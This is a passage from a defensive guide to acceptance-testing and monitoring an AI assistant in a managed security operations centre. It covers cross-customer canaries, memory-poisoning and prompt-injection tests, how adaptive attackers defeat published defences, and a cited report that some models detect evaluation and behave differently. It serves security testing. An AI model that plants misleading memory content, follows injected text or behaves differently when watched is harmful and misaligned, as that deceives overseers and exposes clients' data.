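Approval rules protect the clinic only if the installed software enforces them. A missing search filter, or a gateway that drops a field, can undo a control that looked sound in the design. The SOC should therefore test the system it will run, using the real gateway, data stores, memory software and permissions, but invented data.

### One test for each path

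The table gives a test for each of the four paths that SOC data can take, and one for the tools.

| Path | Test | Measure | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the canary test and held-out attacks on any model the SOC has trained | Exposure; missed attacks before and after training | Training file, canary list, scores |
| Searchable store | Search as each customer for every other customer's canary; add a false report that calls an attack harmless | Canaries that cross; verdicts that change | Identifiers of retrieved records, full answers |
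| Context window | Give the model the same alerts with and without attacker-written text | Missed attacks and false alarms | Full prompts, raw answers, model and prompt versions |
| Outside provider | Send invented secrets through the gateway and record what leaves | Secrets that get past redaction; features that store data | Outgoing requests, account settings |
| Tools | Request forbidden actions, protected targets and unapproved destinations | Requests that the software carries out | Tool calls, firewall logs |

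For the last test, the SOC can replace the model with a script that requests the worst actions the testers can think of. This shows whether the limits hold, regardless of how skilled the testers are at misleading a model.

The SOC should keep the raw answers as well as the scores. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) explains that a model may answer the same prompt differently next time, so the SOC can't rely on recreating the evidence later.

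Testers also need a definition of failure. Siu and colleagues propose four properties that every action must satisfy. For the clinic's alert, the agent must pursue the investigation that the analyst requested, and each query must serve that investigation. The agent must not follow instructions from an unauthorised source, such as a username field, and no information may cross a permission boundary. A run fails if any step violates one of these properties, so an agent that reads the law firm's tickets fails even if it then escalates the clinic's alert correctly.

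### Testing across several sessions

A test that clears the system's memory after each task can't find a leak from one task into the next. According to *Momento* (2026), many agent benchmarks cover only a single session. Benchmarks for long-term memory cover several, but *MemRiskBench* (2026) notes that they measure how well a system recalls facts and leave out the risks.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) comes closer to what a SOC needs. Each session starts with an empty context window, and the software adds retrieved memories to it. After the task, the software passes a record of the session to one of five open-source memory systems, which may rewrite the record or merge it with older entries. The record leaves out the retrieved memories, so old entries are not copied into every new one. A SOC should not leave them out of the records in its own test, because its real software may copy a bad note into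 new entries, where it would remain after an analyst deletes the original.

*MemSecBench* (2026) follows malicious content from when the system saves it, through the harm it causes, to an attempt to remove it without losing good memories. Every combination of agent software and model tested was susceptible.

The managed SOC can reproduce this sequence in three sessions. In the first, a tester puts a false explanation into a clinic log and lets the system save its summary. In the second, a different analyst asks about a similar alert. Someone then deletes the summary, and in the third session the tester repeats the analyst's question to see whether the false explanation has survived elsewhere.

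A supplier's test of a single agent is also poor evidence of how a team of agents will behave. In *AgentCollabBench*, the way the agents were connected explained 7–40% of the variation in how far marked information travelled. The tasks came from software and data engineering, but a SOC that passes cases between triage, investigation and reporting agents has the same reason to test them together.

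### Isolation canaries

To test the separation between customers, the SOC plants a different canary in each customer's data and searches every other customer's outputs for it. With *T* customers, the number of ordered pairs is

$$T(T-1) = 40 \times 39 = 1{,}560$$

The order of each pair matters because a faulty filter might let the clinic's data reach the law firm but not the reverse. The SOC can cover all 1,560 ordered pairs once in 40 runs by asking one question as each customer and searching each result for the other 39 customers' canaries. Ten questions per customer require 400 runs.

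The canary should be in a record that the question is likely to retrieve. For example, the SOC can give all 40 customers an invented ticket about the same outside address, each with its own random case code, and then ask about the address. Each customer's search should find that customer's own code. If it doesn't, the absence of the other 39 codes doesn't show that the customers' data is kept separate, because the search may not be working.

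Testers should search the context window, tool calls and saved notes for other customers' data, as well as the final answer. Isolation has failed if the model receives another customer's ticket, even if its answer doesn't mention it. If the software replaces identifiers with pseudonyms, testers also have to search for the pseudonyms.

Some faults appear only after another failure. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* describes a failed task that restarts on a different machine, where text from an earlier session remains in temporary memory. The SOC should therefore test the system by cancelling some requests halfway, forcing some retries and running several customers' requests at once.

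### What a canary misses

Searching for exact strings won't find leaked information that has been paraphrased. The four models in *AgentCollabBench* repeated between 2.6% and 4.9% of private strings from one task in the next, but this doesn't count paraphrases. To find those, the SOC can plant an invented event, such as a theft from the law firm's payroll server, and have a person check whether answers to another customer reveal it.

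A canary also won't reveal a misapplied rule, such as the clinic's backup note. *PersistBench* (2026) tests a related failure in chat assistants, in which memories from one area of a user's life influence answers about another. It doesn't cover agents that use tools.

A SOC can test for context bleed between two clients, such as a law firm and a clinic, by running the law firm's alerts twice, once with the clinic's notes in the system and once without them. If the clients' data stores are separate, the notes should make no difference. Models vary from run to run, so the SOC should first repeat the alerts with nothing changed. If 2% of verdicts change between identical runs and 9% change when the clinic's notes are present, the notes are probably having an effect.

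### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance that it never works in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a successful attack, the SOC can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, but only for attacks like those in the test. Running one text 300 times gives a bound for that text alone, and running 30 texts ten times each is much weaker evidence than running 300 different texts once each.

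An attack success rate just below 1% may still be too high. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at 1% each has a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.05%, and establishing that would take nearly 6,000 trials without a successful attack.

The bound is misleading for isolation tests because a single badly configured customer could be the only one at risk. One clean test of each of the 1,560 pairs seems to give a rate below 0.2%, but for any one pair tested once, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%. A missing filter usually causes a failure every time, so one test with a working control will probably catch it. Faults that depend on timing or retries need many more tests.

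If one attack in 300 succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 1.6%. The SOC should find out why that attack succeeded before running more trials. It should also treat any leak between customers as a failed test, whatever the overall success rate.

### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* rule is valid only if future attacks resemble the test attacks. An attacker who can see results and try again will look for attacks that the test missed. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always misleads the model. A test of 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can then succeed every time.

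*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Newer defences have the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers used 420 cases for the fixed attacks but only 40 for the adaptive ones, which they had chosen as vulnerable.

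*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before delivery, which let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This supports checking outputs for canaries and known secrets, but such a filter would miss a false "benign" verdict because the verdict contains no secret.

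An attacker on the clinic's network can't normally read the SOC's verdicts, which makes it harder to adapt an attack. They can still notice when an account stays unlocked, or buy the same product and practise on it. The SOC should therefore give its testers a fixed period with a copy of the system, the prompts and the result of every attempt, and record how many attempts they needed for their first success.

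If the testers' attacks fail, the SOC should check that the same method works against an undefended copy of the system. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an adaptive attack tool, but the tool never got a result it could learn from, so the paper does not count the tool's failure as evidence that the defence was robust.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The SOC has to measure missed attacks and false alarms on the same cases, because a useless model can score well on a single measure. A model that labels every alert an attack misses nothing, and if only 1% of alerts are attacks, labelling them all harmless is 99% accurate. The SOC also needs separate results for each task, since planted text affected summaries, labels and recommended responses differently.

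| Task | Missed attack or equivalent | False alarm or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Attacks labelled harmless | Harmless alerts sent to analysts |
| Summary | Important facts left out | Claims that the records don't support |
| Response | Necessary actions left out | Actions that are unnecessary or have the wrong target |
| Search of past cases | Relevant cases not found | Irrelevant cases returned |

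Suppose the managed SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, ten of them real attacks. The model misses 10% of attacks and sends 5% of harmless alerts to analysts. A stricter prompt halves the missed attacks but triples the false alarms. The SOC would catch one more attack every two days, but analysts would get 99 more false alarms every day. At five minutes each, checking them would take analysts just over eight hours a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the missed attacks could do and whether the SOC has the staff to check the extra alerts.

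The SOC should set its limits for acceptance before it sees the test results. It can reject the system for any leak between customers or any forbidden action that the software carries out. For verdicts, it can have analysts judge the same cases as the model, without its help, and require the model to do at least as well as they do. Even if the model catches every attack in a test of 100, its true miss rate on similar attacks could be as high as 3%.

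A SOC can decide separately for each task. It might accept the model for drafting queries and reports but leave analysts to close alerts. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that no product can completely remove the risk of prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

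### Monitoring after launch

Acceptance tests can't cover everything that happens in real use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them and may then behave differently. Realistic test data reduces this problem, but the SOC also has to monitor the system in use.

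Several of the signals below come from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, which proposes them without measuring how well they work.

| Signal | Possible cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A canary in another customer's output, or a cache hit under the wrong customer's identifier | Reused context | Compare the two sessions' records |
| A jump in "benign" verdicts for one rule or customer | Planted text, bad precedents or a changed model | Have analysts triage a sample without the model |
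| One document retrieved for many unrelated cases | A document written to match many searches | Read it and check its source |
| A rise in outbound data | A leak through a tool, or a new batch job | Match destinations and sizes to open cases |
| Repeated failed tool calls | An attacker refining an injection | Read the text that came before each call |
| A model or prompt version that differs from the accepted one | A provider's update or an unapproved edit | Stop automatic actions and retest |

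The SOC can estimate how large a jump in verdicts should raise an alarm. If a rule produces 200 alerts a week and the model normally labels 90% of them benign, the expected number of benign verdicts is 180, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. A week with 193 or more would be unusual. Alerts often come in related groups, so the actual count varies more than this calculation suggests. The SOC should also compare each week with the results at acceptance, because an attacker who changes the verdicts gradually won't cause a large change from one week to the next.

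Random checks can find errors that don't change the totals. If 1% of "benign" verdicts are wrong and analysts recheck 50 a week, they have an 87% chance of checking at least one wrong verdict within four weeks.

The SOC should retest the affected paths after any change to the model, prompts, tools, memory software, search index or gateway. Adding a 41st customer adds 80 ordered pairs to the isolation test, two for each of the 40 existing customers. Providers can also change a hosted model without much notice, so the SOC should run a small fixed set of alerts every day and compare the answers.

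These checks need more data than the model versions and document identifiers the SOC stores for rollback. CoSAI also recommends recording the user, prompt, answer and tool calls for each request, with an identifier that links them across systems. Such a log contains nearly everything confidential the model has read. The SOC should keep each customer's log separate, restrict access to it and delete it on a schedule.

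### Responding to a suspected compromise

The SOC should first suspend the model's automatic actions and stop it from saving new memories. Analysts can continue to triage alerts by hand. The SOC needs to rehearse switching to manual triage, because the managed SOC's 40 customers may depend on the model by the time it has to switch.

Next, the SOC should copy the prompts, answers, memories, search index and settings. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, which matters most for steps that destroy evidence, such as clearing memory. Withdrawing a tool's permissions destroys no evidence, so it shouldn't wait for the copies. If an outside provider runs the model, the SOC should ask it to preserve any logs it has. Under zero retention, the provider may have no logs, so the SOC's own records could be the only evidence.

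The SOC then has to find every verdict that the planted content could have influenced. Suppose a false note entered the clinic's store on March 3 and an analyst found it on March 24. The records show that the software retrieved the note, or a summary based on it, for 210 alerts, and that the model helped close 140 of them. At ten minutes each, analysts would need about 23 hours to triage the 140 again. They should start with alerts about administrators and important servers. If the records don't show what the software retrieved, the SOC has to review every alert that the model helped close in those three weeks.

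Analysts should do this work without the model and without seeing its earlier verdicts. A different model might accept the same false explanation, since it would read the same logs. CoSAI suggests using AI to summarise evidence after an incident, but also warns that attackers can target the tools investigators use.

Once it has the copies, the SOC can delete the planted content and everything derived from it, and retrain any model trained on that material. It should then repeat the original attack and the acceptance tests, and after that restore automatic actions one type at a time.

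A managed SOC should notify every affected customer, including those whose data did not leak but whose alerts it had to triage again. It must do so without revealing one customer's incident to another. Deadlines for notifying regulators vary by country and industry, so the SOC should get legal advice early.

### How official guidance compares

The NCSC's advice agrees most closely with the evidence from adaptive attacks. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts.

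The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit software security project, is more useful after an incident. It has separate instructions for attacks on the AI system, its supply chain and an outside model provider. It also recommends using canary prompts to detect leaks, and separating users' contexts during containment. For planning attack exercises, CoSAI refers readers to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE.

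NIST's most relevant guidance is still in development. Its draft Cyber AI Profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A SOC's language model falls under at least the first two. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, known as COSAiS until October 2026, will adapt its standard security controls to language-model assistants and agents. As of October 20, the project had published an outline only for predictive AI. Rao and colleagues also found that best practices for monitoring were at an early stage.

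NIST has no finished overlay for language-model agents yet, so a supplier can't cite one as proof of security. A buyer should ask for the supplier's test records, including the failed runs, and repeat the isolation test on its own installation.
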